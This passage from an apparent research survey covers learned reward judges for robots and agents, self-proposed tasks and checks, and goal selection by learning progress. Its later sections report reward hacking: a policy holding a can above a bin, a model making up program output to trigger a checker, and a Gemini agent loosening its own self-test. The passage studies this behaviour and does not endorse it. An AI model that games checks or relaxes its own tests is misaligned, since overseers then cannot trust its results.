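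When two images differ only slightly, general-purpose models do little better than guessing. *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a gripper one millimetre out of place can ruin an attempt. Given pairs of images from eight simulated kitchen tasks, Gemini 3 picked the image that showed more progress 54.7% of the time. A much smaller model reached 93.6% after training on the robot's own successes and failures, and 88.6% after training on successes alone. This smaller model acts as a critic that compares the predicted outcomes of several possible actions, and the robot carries out the best one. The critic is not used as a training reward.

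Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding DINO*, use a far smaller judge. Two frozen networks, one for images and one for sentences, feed a small trainable network that outputs a score $s$. The training data come from 24 simulated tasks for which engineers had already written dense rewards. For two states, the network minimises

$$\ell = \log\left(1 + \exp\left(-\frac{y\,(s_0 - s_1)}{\tau}\right)\right)$$

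where $y$ is 1 if the first state has the higher true reward and −1 if the second does. With $\tau = 2$ and a score difference of 2, the loss is 0.31 if the order is right and 1.31 if it is wrong. The network thus learns the order of states without having to reproduce the exact rewards.

Krack and colleagues do not use the score as the reward itself. They keep the simulator's yes/no signal for success and add a shaping term, like the one that had helped LC-RL:

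$$F = \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

Here $\phi$ is the network's score. If it rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the robot gains 0.194. If it then falls back to 0.4, the robot loses 0.204, so moving back and forth earns nothing. In theory, this kind of shaping never changes which policy is best. The proof requires $\phi$ to depend on the full state, but a camera image may not show all of it.

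Agents tried eight of the training tasks and solved most of them only with the engineers' dense reward or with this shaping. The yes/no signal alone was enough for a few, and none of the rewards was enough for assembly. The network had more trouble with new tasks. After learning about opening a drawer, it ranked states for closing one correctly only 51% of the time. Krack and colleagues attribute this to the true reward for closing, which is zero almost everywhere in random attempts and so provides a poor reference ranking.

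### Reusing the robot's own encoder

A robot that learned by imitation already has a network that processes camera images, as well as recordings of successful attempts. Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding*, propose to build the judge from these alone. The robot stores a vector for the last image of every successful demonstration. After a new attempt, it computes the average squared distance $d$ from its final image to the $k$ nearest of these vectors, and turns it into a score:

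$$s = \exp(-d/\tau)$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, a distance of 0.02 gives a score of 0.82 and a distance of 0.2 gives 0.14. To avoid rewarding a momentary match, the robot can use the lowest score over the last several frames.

This resembles RIG's distance between encoded images, except that the goal has many example images and the encoder comes from a network trained to choose actions. It needs no separate judge and little extra computing, but so far it is only a proposal. The only result is that the existing robot arm, without any such reward, puts a cube in a container in 28 of 50 attempts. Schaffer and colleagues plan to test, among other things, whether its encoder distinguishes a cube in the container from one held just above it.

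### How accurate the judges are

A judge can look more reliable on data from its own makers than it is elsewhere. On the RoboReward benchmark of 2,831 episodes, Lee and colleagues' larger model had an average error of 0.67 grades, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini and 0.81 for GPT-5. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) tested the same model on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources and measured a balanced accuracy of only 0.62. All five specialised judges for which a comparison was possible did worse than the general models they came from. Together with RoboJev's results, this suggests that fine-tuning mostly teaches a judge about particular robots and cameras.

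Gemini 3 Flash had the highest score in FailBench, 0.77. It did well when an object had visibly moved and badly when success depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. On an assembly board with many such parts, no model scored above 0.60. When the evidence was unclear, the models tended to judge the attempt a success, and longer reasoning did not correct this. Cropping the video to the decisive area raised the best model's score by 2.3 points.

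When an agent rarely succeeds, a judge with an accuracy of 0.77 rewards mostly failures. Suppose one attempt in 100 is a success, and the judge correctly classifies 77% of successes and 77% of failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts about 8 of the 10 successes and 228 of the 990 failures, so 97% of the rewards go to failures. VLMeg's screening helps by removing most of the hopeless attempts before they reach the verifier.

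FailBench did not include the newest models, but Liang and colleagues tested 27 judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best were quite good at judging whole attempts. When several attempts at a task differed in how much the robot had completed, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete one at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half for random choice.

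The judges were much worse at detecting when a robot undid its own progress. Shown the frames in order, GPT-6.1 Sol detected only 24% of these setbacks, though 74% of the setbacks it reported were real. In one video, a robot putting books back knocks over the shelf. Of nine judges, five lowered their score, and two ended with a higher score than before the accident. Most judges also missed objects in the wrong place, because carrying a cup to the wrong plate looks just like carrying it to the right one. When the camera didn't show the spot that determined success, no judge had a way to mark the outcome as unclear.

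### Sparse verdicts or dense progress

Liu and colleagues conclude that vision-language models should detect success instead of predicting a numerical reward. They argue that these models learned to answer questions about images, whereas estimating precise progress is an unfamiliar task that requires fine-tuning on many labelled robot videos. Fine-tuning also rules out the strongest closed models. They think rewards from success detection can improve a policy that already partly works but give poor guidance to one learning from scratch.

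Their experiments support this less strongly than the results on 12 tasks suggest. VLMeg includes a dense reward for following the generated video, and agents learned much more slowly without it. None of the rival rewards had such a term, and only one had access to the expert videos. For four of the five rivals, Liu and colleagues also computed a single score at the end of the episode and gave it to every step, so the reward did not identify which steps had helped, even when it came from a model that measures progress from frame to frame.

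Lee and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in simulation. They fine-tuned separate vision-language models to predict success or failure, progress on a continuous scale, and progress in five grades. Agents learned almost as fast from either kind of predicted progress as from the simulator's true yes/no reward, but much more slowly from predicted success. Since the true reward was also yes/no, the slow learning came from errors in predicting success rather than from the yes/no format. One likely reason is that misjudging a near miss shifts a grade by one or two levels but reverses a yes/no reward.

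However, all the rewards in this test came at the end of the episode, so it supports using finer grades but does not show that rewards should come more often. Querying an end-of-episode judge more often can even make the agent worse. When Wu and colleagues queried RoboReward every ten steps, their agent's score fell from 55.6% to 53.4%.

Frequent rewards can also guide an agent that has not yet had a success. In Krack and colleagues' experiments, most tasks were unsolvable with the yes/no signal alone. But the judges' failure to detect setbacks is most harmful when they score every few steps. Liang and colleagues found that dense scores mostly follow how far the attempt seems to have advanced, even when the task has gone backwards.

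The best-supported approach is to have a strong model judge the finished attempt and to use dense scores only as guidance during it. VLMeg does this. Rewarding DINO also uses its dense score only as guidance, but it uses the simulator to determine success. Rewarding DINO's guidance largely cancels out over an episode, which is an advantage over VLMeg, which requires balancing the success bonus against the guidance by hand. With a bonus of 1 instead of 10, VLMeg agents on one task mostly followed the video and learned poorly, and with a bonus of 50, learning on another task became unstable. Policies can also exploit errors in either kind of reward, which is a separate problem.

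### The same judge for commands and chosen goals

A judge that takes an image and a sentence can grade an attempt at a goal regardless of who wrote the sentence. RoboReward can grade an attempt to put a cup on a shelf whether a user asked for it or the robot chose the goal itself. IMAGINE needed its partner to use a word many times before its success test could apply that word to new goals. A pretrained judge can grade attempts at a goal that the agent has just generated or that a language model proposed.

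This works only for judges that need nothing but a sentence. VLMeg requires expert videos, the staged rewards require an expert's run, and Schaffer and colleagues' robot requires successful demonstrations, so an agent can't use any of them for a goal that nobody has shown it. VLMeg's questions also contain more than the task's name. For pressing a button, the researchers specify that the task is still unfinished if the post under the button has become shorter but the button isn't fully down. A self-directed agent would have to write such rules for its own goals, and its designers could no longer check each one in advance.

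None of these studies let the robot choose what to practise. They show that instructed and self-directed agents could use the same judge, but they measured its accuracy only on goals that people had picked and could film. A robot's own goals might depend more often on contact or on things out of view, where the judges are least accurate. An agent practising alone also has no user to check the result and correct the judge's mistakes.

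The standard for success still comes from people. Human evaluators graded part of RoboReward's training data, and the progress labels in *Large Reward Models* follow the pace of demonstrations. RoboJev learned partly from other models, which had learned from human text and images. Schaffer and colleagues call their reward "intrinsic" because the robot computes it with its own perception, but they note that people still specify the task, and they distinguish this reward from curiosity. In Oudeyer and Kaplan's terms, such a reward is internal but not intrinsic. A robot that used it to pursue goals of its own choosing would still be comparing its results with successes that people had demonstrated.

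## Agents that write both their tasks and the tests for them

In the experiments with robot judges, people chose every task. A language model can instead propose the tasks itself and write a test for each one. This gives an agent an almost unlimited supply of goals, but usually no person looks at a goal or its test before the agent trains on them.

### From proposal to reward

Suppose an agent is learning to use a copy of an online shop. The training loop might run as follows:

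1. A language model explores the shop and proposes a task, such as "put a blue mug in the basket".
2. It writes a check for the task or leaves the verdict to another judge.
3. A filter discards impossible tasks and checks that crash.
4. The agent attempts the task, often several times.
5. The check scores each attempt.
6. Training adjusts the agent's policy to earn higher scores.
7. The language model proposes new tasks, in some systems after seeing the agent's latest results.

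In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (2025), an agent in the role of challenger tries out the tools in its environment, then writes a task and a function that checks whether the task has been completed. An executor trains on these tasks. They may differ from the tasks people will eventually set, so the training helps only if both need similar skills.

Recent systems use three kinds of check:

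| Check | Example | What determines success | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code run on the environment's state | The basket contains a blue mug | A condition that the language model wrote | The condition may not match the task |
| Program executor | Python works out what a function returns | The result of running the program | The answer is right, but the question may be pointless |
| A second model's verdict | A model scores a video of a game | The model's interpretation of the video | The verdict itself may be wrong |

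### Goals as code

In *Autotelic LLM-Based Exploration for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2024), Pourcel, Carta and colleagues had a language model write goals as reward-function code, guided by estimates of their difficulty and learnability. A single goal-conditioned agent trained on these goals and favoured those on which it was improving. In preliminary experiments, more of the goals were learnable than with an adapted version of OMNI-EPIC, a system that writes code for whole environments. *CODE-SHARP* (2026) continues this work with skills written as hierarchical reward programs.

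*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) uses code to check tasks in synthetic copies of websites. Each task consists of a sentence and a Python program. The program first confirms that the task is feasible. After an attempt, it tests conditions on the site's final state and returns 1 or 0.

Such a check always gives the same result on the same state, but it only determines whether the written condition holds, not whether the condition captures the goal. For the mug, a language model might write a condition that checks whether the basket contains a blue mug. An agent that puts the shop's entire stock in the basket would pass. If the condition also requires the basket to contain exactly one item, an agent that adds only a blue mug fails whenever the basket already had something in it. Running the code more often doesn't reveal either mistake. Someone has to compare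 the condition with the sentence that states the goal and think of cases where one is satisfied and the other isn't.

Even engineers who write these conditions by hand have to revise them. *SIMA 2* (2025), a report by the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind on an agent that plays 3D video games, gives an example. Commercial games don't usually expose their internal state, so the team's code looks for on-screen text that signals success. The original checks counted a success as soon as the text appeared. For many tasks, the text now has to stay on the screen for several seconds, and some tasks also limit what the agent may do afterwards. These changes make an agent that flicks through menus at random less likely to pass.

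A task can have a correct check and still not be worth practising. *AutoGym* (2026) warns that when a language model writes a task in a single pass, a model of similar ability can often solve it despite its convoluted wording, so the difficulty is largely superficial. A system can find out how difficult a task really is by letting the agent try it.

### Coding puzzles that Python can settle

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a language model on puzzles of its own making. The model writes a Python program $p$ and an input $i$, and Python runs the program to get the output $o$. The model then has to work out one of the three from the others. For a program that squares a number, with the input −3 and the output 9, the puzzles are:

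- **Deduction:** predict the output from the program and the input.
- **Abduction:** find an input that produces the output. Here 3 is as good an answer as −3, because Python only checks whether the program returns 9.
- **Induction:** write the program, given a description and half of a set of input-output pairs. The other half tests the answer.

Before a puzzle enters training, its program must run without errors, avoid a list of risky packages and return the same output when run twice. The collection began with one program that returns its input. For deduction and abduction, the model is given several earlier puzzles whenever it proposes a new one, and the new one must be different.

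The same model earns rewards for solving puzzles and for proposing them. A correct solution earns 1. If $\bar{r}$ is the share of attempts that solve a puzzle, its proposer earns

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the solver makes eight attempts at each puzzle, the reward is 0.875 for a puzzle solved once, 0.5 for one solved four times, and zero for one never solved. The reward is therefore highest for puzzles that the solver almost never gets right, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. The formula can also reward puzzles that teach nothing, such as a true-or-false puzzle where the solver can only guess, which would keep getting a reward of about 0.5. Colas and colleagues describe a filter from 2021 that addresses this by also requiring the agent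 to outperform a control policy. A solver that only guesses would do no better than a control that also guesses.

The table compares the resulting model with models trained on problems people selected. All have seven billion parameters and come from the Qwen2.5 family. The scores are averages over standard tests.

| Model | Selected problems | Coding | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder before training | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
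| The same model after Absolute Zero | None | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Best rival at coding (CodeR1) | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| Best rival overall (ORZ) | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |

Practising code puzzles raised the model's maths score by 15 points, although models trained on maths problems still did better. Larger models gained more. A model with three billion parameters improved overall by 5.7 points, and one with fourteen billion improved by 13.2.

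The reward for proposing puzzles contributed little. In tests with a general-purpose Qwen model, the full method scored 46.8 overall, and training only the solver lowered this to 45.4. The score was 43.8 without earlier puzzles as examples and 43.3 with only deduction puzzles. The variety of the puzzles therefore seems to have mattered more than fine control over their difficulty.

Running the program in Python fully checks answers to deduction and abduction puzzles, because the question is about what the program does. The check is less reliable for induction, because the method places no constraints on the proposer's description of the program. Suppose the program raises 2 to the power of its input, the description is "doubles the number" and the visible pairs are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4. A solver that follows the description predicts 6 for the input 3, but the hidden pair is 3 → 8, so the check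 penalises the solver for the proposer's mistake.

The executor also doesn't check the reasoning behind an answer. A version based on Llama 3.1 once wrote that the aim was to "outsmart" intelligent machines and less intelligent humans. This didn't directly affect its reward, which depends on the answer and its format. Zhao and colleagues conclude that people still need to oversee a system that doesn't need human-written tasks.

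### A task setter and a scorer in video games

Most goals in a video game can't be reduced to a program's output. SIMA 2 therefore uses models from Google's Gemini family for every part of the loop. The agent itself is a fine-tuned Gemini model that sees the screen and controls the game with a keyboard and mouse. A second Gemini model watches the game and sets tasks that the agent can probably achieve from its current situation. A third gives a video of the attempt a score from 0 to 100.

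The scorer follows a rubric that covers whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success. The team adjusted the rubric's wording until the scores agreed with people's preferences between pairs of attempts in a small dataset.

The team tested the method in ASKA, a Viking village-building game that the agent had not previously trained on. The agent initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire. After several rounds of training on its own scored attempts, it passed every task, and its average score exceeded that of experienced players. But the model that measured this improvement had also supplied the training scores, so the agent had practised for the rubric, which the human players presumably had not done.

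A second experiment provides better evidence because it measured the agent's progress in the game itself rather than relying on the scorer. The task setter chose what the agent practised and used the scores to focus on weak skills, such as using the game's unfamiliar crafting menu. People then guided the trained agent through the game with instructions. It got much further than the original agent and built a shelter within an hour.

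The agent also practised in photorealistic worlds generated by Genie 3, a model that produces interactive environments. Its scores rose on nearly all tasks in urban settings, often by at least 25 points. They also rose on most tasks in natural settings, where it had not practised, though the same scorer produced these scores.

The task setter and the scorer don't have to be good at the game. Without training on gameplay, Gemini Pro completed only 7% of the automatically checked tasks in the team's ten training environments. Proposing tasks and judging videos seem to be easier for these models than playing, and the loop uses those two abilities to produce training data.

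### Learning progress

Ideally, an agent that can generate thousands of goals would practise those on which it is about to improve the most. If $P_t(g)$ is the agent's probability of achieving goal $g$ after $t$ episodes, its learning progress over the next $k$ episodes of practice is

$$LP_t^k(g) = P_{t+k}(g) - P_t(g)$$

Since the agent can't know its future success rate, it uses its recent improvement, $P_t(g) - P_{t-k}(g)$, as an estimate.

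Akakzia, Colas and colleagues (2020), in *Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation*, applied the rule that multiplies learning progress by one minus the success rate. Their agent, DECSTR, learns to arrange three blocks. It divides its goals into five groups by when it discovered them, because it tends to discover easier goals earlier. For each group, it takes its latest 1,800 self-tests and compares the success rate in the recent half, $C_i$, with the rate in the earlier half. The difference is $LP_i$. Each group gets a weight $w_i$, and the agent picks it with a probability equal to its share of the total weight:

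$$w_i = |LP_i| \times (1 - C_i), \qquad P_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose an agent has three goals, one almost mastered, one improving and one impossible:

| Goal | Earlier success | Recent success | Learning progress | Chance by progress alone | Chance by the full rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 29% | 1% |
| Improving | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 71% | 99% |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

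For the improving goal, the weight is $0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$. For the mastered goal, it is $0.02 \times 0.08 = 0.0016$, so the factor $1 - C_i$ keeps the agent from spending much time on a skill it already has. Because of the absolute value, the agent also returns to skills it is losing. A goal whose success rate fell from 0.9 to 0.6 would also have a weight of 0.12, so the agent would practise it as often as the improving one.

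The rule never picks the impossible goal, but a difficult goal that the agent has never achieved also has zero progress. The agent still has to try some goals at random to discover which are merely difficult.

### Predicting progress on thousands of goals

Testing the agent on every goal is too slow when there are thousands of them, and tracking only the goals it practises misses improvements on similar goals. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to predict the agent's success rate from the wording of the goal and the initial scene. It updates this predictor on the outcomes of recent episodes and keeps earlier versions to estimate progress. If the current version predicts 0.5 for a goal and the older one predicted 0.2, the estimated progress is 0.3. Similar goals get similar predictions, so practice with one plant also updates the estimates for other plants.

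Gaven and colleagues tested this in Little-Zoo, a text version of IMAGINE's Playground. Growing a carnivore takes several steps in the right order, and without water in the scene, the agent can't grow the plants it needs. Of the 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible and only 0.1% involved growing carnivores.

MAGELLAN picks goals in proportion to their estimated progress, without the factor $1 - C_i$. After 500,000 episodes, it was the only method without hand-made groups of goals to reach at least 90% success in every category. An agent that tracked each goal separately never mastered the carnivore goals. On goals outside the training set, MAGELLAN's predicted success rates were off by 0.11 on average. The agent that tracked goals separately was off by 0.53, because it predicted a success rate of zero for every new goal. MAGELLAN's average error was higher on new carnivore goals, at 0.30.

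A method that used expert-defined groups of goals learned even faster than MAGELLAN. One of its five groups contained all the impossible goals. Both methods chose at random at least 20% of the time. When they did, MAGELLAN drew a random goal, which was a carnivore goal once in a thousand draws, while the other method drew a random group, so it got a carnivore goal once in five. The experts' knowledge of which goals were impossible therefore gave that method a considerable advantage.

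MAGELLAN covers only the choice of goals, because Little-Zoo supplies the goals and a reliable test of success. An agent that writes its own tests would also have to make sure that a rising success rate reflects growing skill.

### Do language models choose useful goals?

Many systems ask a language model which goals are interesting, assuming it has learned from people's writing what they find interesting. Molinaro and colleagues tested this assumption with a potion game. Players chose which potions to brew for 144 rounds, then took a surprise test on the recipes for all six. A player who kept brewing the same potion would do well in the game but badly on the test.

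People got 40% of their recipes right during the game and 64% in the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during the game but worse in the test. Both models preferred recipes with two ingredients to those with four. Choosing potions by learning progress would have discouraged them from repeating one they had already solved, because their success rate on it could not rise. Three of the five models also favoured the first potion on the list, although a potion's position doesn't affect how much there is to learn from it.

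Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. It chose a less varied mix of potions than people did, but its test score was almost perfect. A model can therefore learn well without choosing goals as people do, and Molinaro and colleagues note that imitating people is not always desirable. The models date from 2025, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Prompting it to reason step by step narrowed the gap between game and test. A newer model, GPT-5.4, played the original version on screen and still differed from people.

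These results are a reason not to rely on a language model's judgment alone when choosing an agent's goals. It looks safer to have the language model propose goals and to use the agent's measured progress to determine which ones it practises, as Pourcel and colleagues do.

### Agents without an assigned task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave six language models no task and told them they could do what they wanted. Each model was run three times and could store notes and send messages to an operator. Seven of the 18 runs turned into projects, including all those with GPT-5 and o3. In one run, o3 designed a variant of an ant-inspired algorithm, wrote a simulation it could not run, and found four bugs by working through the code. In four other runs the models experimented on their own thinking, and in the remaining seven, including all three with Claude Opus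 4.1, they developed theories about their own nature. The models had no outside world to act on, and the prompt told them about their cycles and memory, which probably encouraged this introspection.

One of the Gemini runs shows how easily an agent can relax its own test. The agent predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator, but it read its notes instead. It described that choice as consistent with its nature, and for the next test it predicted only a broad category of action. The broader prediction was more likely to succeed, but it didn't require the agent to understand its behaviour any better. In the study by Cloos and colleagues, by contrast, the agent that cancelled its juggling record made its rules stricter.

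The agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, which used a model with four billion parameters, mostly chose familiar programming exercises. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs that test for perfect numbers. When it did not record that it had finished a task, it often proposed the same one again. Recording the task, the action and the outcome together led to the most varied tasks.

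The agents on Cloos and colleagues' island had more to do. They stacked blocks, climbed hills, drew pictures with blocks and invented a form of bowling. One agent drew a new figure in each of 25 consecutive hours but never learned to climb onto a platform. To test whether the agents had learned anything from these activities, the researchers compared them with newcomers to the island on four tasks. The experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the newcomers, but did no better at building a single tall tower.

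The underlying model had not changed, so the agents had learned through the notes they kept. One agent noted that throwing a rock hard enough produces new blocks. When the researchers deleted every mention of this, the agent built two towers in an hour instead of six. Six agents also discovered that a block flies much higher if they throw it while jumping. The designers hadn't known that their simulator allowed this, so they could not have set it as a task.

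## What happens when the learned measure of success is wrong

When a robot succeeds in only 1% of its attempts, even a judge much more accurate than any in FailBench rewards mostly failures. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of the successes and 5% of the failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts on average 9.5 of the 10 successes and 49.5 of the 990 failures, so only about 16% of the rewarded attempts are successes.

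If $p$ is the agent's success rate, $t$ the share of successes the judge accepts and $f$ the share of failures it accepts, then the share of rewarded attempts that really succeeded is

$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

With the same judge, the share of rewards that go to real successes rises to 68% for an agent that succeeds in 10% of its attempts, and to 95% for one that succeeds in half. For that share to reach 90% at a success rate of 1%, the judge could accept only about one failure in a thousand.

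The harm depends on what the agent does with the rewards. If it imitates the accepted attempts, five out of six of its examples are failures. Reinforcement learning is more forgiving, because a success earns 0.95 on average and a failure only 0.05. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) works out the average reward for this situation:

$$q = tp + f(1-p) = f + Jp, \qquad J = t - f$$

Statisticians call $J$ Youden's index. Here it is 0.9, so ten more successes per hundred attempts add nine rewards. If $J$ is positive and the error rates stay fixed, errors weaken the reward without reversing it, but $f$ often changes during training.

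### How training increases false positives

Suppose the robot has to drop a can into a bin, and the judge wrongly accepts every attempt in which the robot only holds the can above the bin, but rejects all other failures. If 5% of failures are of this kind, the judge's false positive rate is 5%. Holding the can above the bin earns a reward every time, while a real success is harder to achieve and earns one only 95% of the time, so the policy learns to hold the can. Once it does this in nearly every attempt, the same judge has a false positive rate close to 100%.

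When the learned measure of success is wrong, a policy can score well on the reward used in training without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. This is called *reward hacking*. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that a high reward usually goes with good behaviour early in training. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards behaviour that was rare in the judge's training data, where the judge's scores are least reliable.

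In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to fit a nut onto a peg, using only a vision-language model's yes/no classifications of success as the reward. Over five runs, the arm collected more and more reward but never completed the task. The model tended to classify attempts as successful too early, for example when the arm had only picked the object up.

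Training seems to encourage such bad habits, rather than just preserve those the agent already had. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions about images or refuse to. The crudest reward scored only the form of an answer and favoured refusals. As the smallest model's reward rose under this scheme, its answers got worse according to a much larger model, which classed 42.6% of them as reward hacking. The share was even higher among answers that earned more reward than before training.

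### Trading false positives for false negatives

Gumbsch and colleagues' remedy, Demo2Reward, leaves the judge itself unchanged and rewrites the instruction it receives:

1. A person demonstrates the task a few times and labels the moments at which it is complete. Three demonstrations were enough in simulation.
2. The system cuts each demonstration into clips that start at the beginning and stop at successive moments. A clip that stops too early serves as an example of failure.
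3. The judge classifies the clips using the current instruction.
4. A second model sees some of the judge's mistakes and proposes a better instruction.
5. The system keeps the new instruction if it scores higher. After 100 rounds, it fixes the instruction for the whole of training.

The score is the share of failures the judge rejects plus 0.01 times the share of successes it accepts. For a task in which the arm puts a can in its place, the original instruction scored $0.739 + 0.01 = 0.749$ and the final one scored about 1.007. An instruction that makes the judge reject everything would score 1, only slightly less than the final instruction. Searches can get stuck on such instructions, so the team ran ten searches and kept the best result.

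The final instruction reduced false positives on the can task from 26.1% to zero, but the share of successes the judge recognised fell from 100% to 68.8%. Some instructions were odd, such as one that describes a blue stick as red, apparently because the judge identified it as red.

Policies learned better with the new instructions. On four simulated tasks, Demo2Reward beat every other reward based on a vision-language model, including RoboReward, which barely worked on them. With Demo2Reward, a real robot arm learned to put a lid on a pot about as well as it did with a hand-written test of success.

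These results are better evidence than the false positive rate of zero, which the team measured on the same clips it had used to tune the instruction. All the failures in those clips are unfinished parts of good attempts, so they don't include the strange failures a policy may discover later. The policies also learned directly from the demonstrations, which probably made successes more common than in the 1% example.

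Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, use a stricter threshold instead. Their robot arm practises in a video model that predicts what its actions would lead to. A judge picks out the imagined attempts that succeeded, and the policy learns to imitate them, so every false positive becomes a bad example. The judge accepted too much when it simply answered yes or no. Guo and colleagues therefore accept an attempt only if the judge gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. They compared both rules on 40 attempts that they had labelled by hand:

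| | Plain yes/no | Probability above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted | 15 | 10 |
| Successes rejected | 7 | 12 |
| Failures accepted | 8 | 2 |
| Failures rejected | 10 | 16 |
| Real successes among accepted attempts | 65% | 83% |

The threshold removed six of the eight false positives, but it also rejected a third of the successes that the judge had previously accepted. The judge classified 26 attempts correctly instead of 25. Losing those successes is acceptable in this method because the video model can easily produce hundreds more attempts. It would matter more if every attempt took a minute on a real robot.

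A threshold like this would work poorly for a robot that rarely succeeds. With the same error rates and a success rate of 1%, only 4% of the accepted attempts would be real successes. Guo and colleagues' robot already succeeded 46% of the time before this training. After two rounds it reached 86.8%, compared with 75.2% for a robot that imitated only its real successes. They did not compare policies trained with and without the threshold, so how much it contributed to this improvement is unknown.

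### Errors that a policy can and cannot exploit

On the can task, Demo2Reward lowered the judge's Youden's index ($J$) from 0.74 to 0.69, yet the policy learned more. The index weights false positives and false negatives equally, but they can affect training very differently. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) had already found that false positives harm instruction-following agents more than false negatives do, although it represented false negatives with an agent that received no reward for following instructions.

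In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards for language models and concluded that the harm depends less on how often a judge errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. A *random* error may depend on whether the policy succeeds or fails, but not on anything else it does. A *systematic* error depends on some other feature of the behaviour, such as holding a can above a bin, so the policy can learn to produce that feature.

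Policies can tolerate many random errors in the reward. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when trained without errors. But a different model collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) varied the rates of random false positives and false negatives in the reward for a model that writes code. The model's best score was 0.892 with both rates at 5%, 0.851 at 40%, and 0.781 at 50%, where the reward contains no information about whether the code works. Because the score fell by only 0.111 even with an uninformative reward, the small loss at 40% is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears.

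Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors directly. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and built specific faults into a checker that was otherwise correct:

| Fault in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower learning, mostly with a similar final result |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, with a similar final result |
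| Accepts answers close to the correct one | Stops improving early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stops improving at 64.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Falls to 0.6% |

With a correct checker, accuracy reached 85.6%. When the checker accepted near misses, almost every answer earned a reward by about step 50, so the rewards no longer distinguished good answers from bad ones. The words "Certainly" and "python" had such different effects because a model can write "Certainly" and still do the sum, whereas to get "python" into its answers, the model began to write programs it couldn't run and make up their output.

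The outcome depended on how often the model already produced the trigger and how much extra reward the trigger brought. The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict the outcome. The model did not learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time.

Some systematic errors are also harmless, at least for a while. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small model on 250 programming tasks twice, once with the original tests, about three per task, and once with about a hundred different tests per task. The original tests accept certain wrong programs every time, which inflated the model's training reward by 8.37 percentage points. Nearly half of the wrongly rewarded programs contained real bugs. On new tasks, however, the two trained models differed by only 0.2 points. The share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow during training, and the model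 had produced the same wrong outputs before training started. Zhang limits the finding to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and short training.

One reason these errors did not spread may be that each belonged to a single task. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studies this with a tiny network that multiplies single digits. For each of 64 questions, a checker accepts the correct answer and one wrong answer. The researchers varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer while keeping the total number of errors fixed.

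An answer becomes more likely when it earns more than the average reward, and less likely when it earns less. Suppose the checker accepts a certain wrong answer on a share $u$ of the questions, and the average reward is $V$. The wrong answer then earns $1 - V$ more than average where the checker accepts it, and $V$ less where the checker rejects it. If all questions influence one another equally, the overall push is

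$$u(1-V) - (1-u)V = u - V$$

If the checker accepts a particular wrong answer on half of the questions, the model learns to give that answer more often while its average reward is below 0.5, and less often once its average reward rises above that. If the checker accepts the wrong answer on only one question, training on all the other questions makes it less likely.

The experiments broadly support this. Before training, 12.8% of rewarded answers were wrong. After training, the share fell to 2.5% when each question had its own accepted error, and rose to 16.0% when all questions shared one. One of the ten runs caused most of that rise, but with a higher learning rate the shared error spread in all ten. When each question had its own copy of the network, sharing the error made almost no difference.

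Li and colleagues also repaired the checker in two ways, each of which removed the same number of errors. The model was 8 points more accurate when they removed the shared error than when they removed the scattered ones. At the higher learning rate, the difference was 38 points.

A goal-conditioned policy also uses one network for many goals. If a judge counts an object held above any container as success, the robot is rewarded for the same trick under hundreds of goals, and the trick should spread if Li and colleagues' reasoning applies. This extrapolates from a network with about 100,000 parameters. Gupta and Joshi's evidence is also narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, mostly on mathematics.

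### When the agent chooses its own goals

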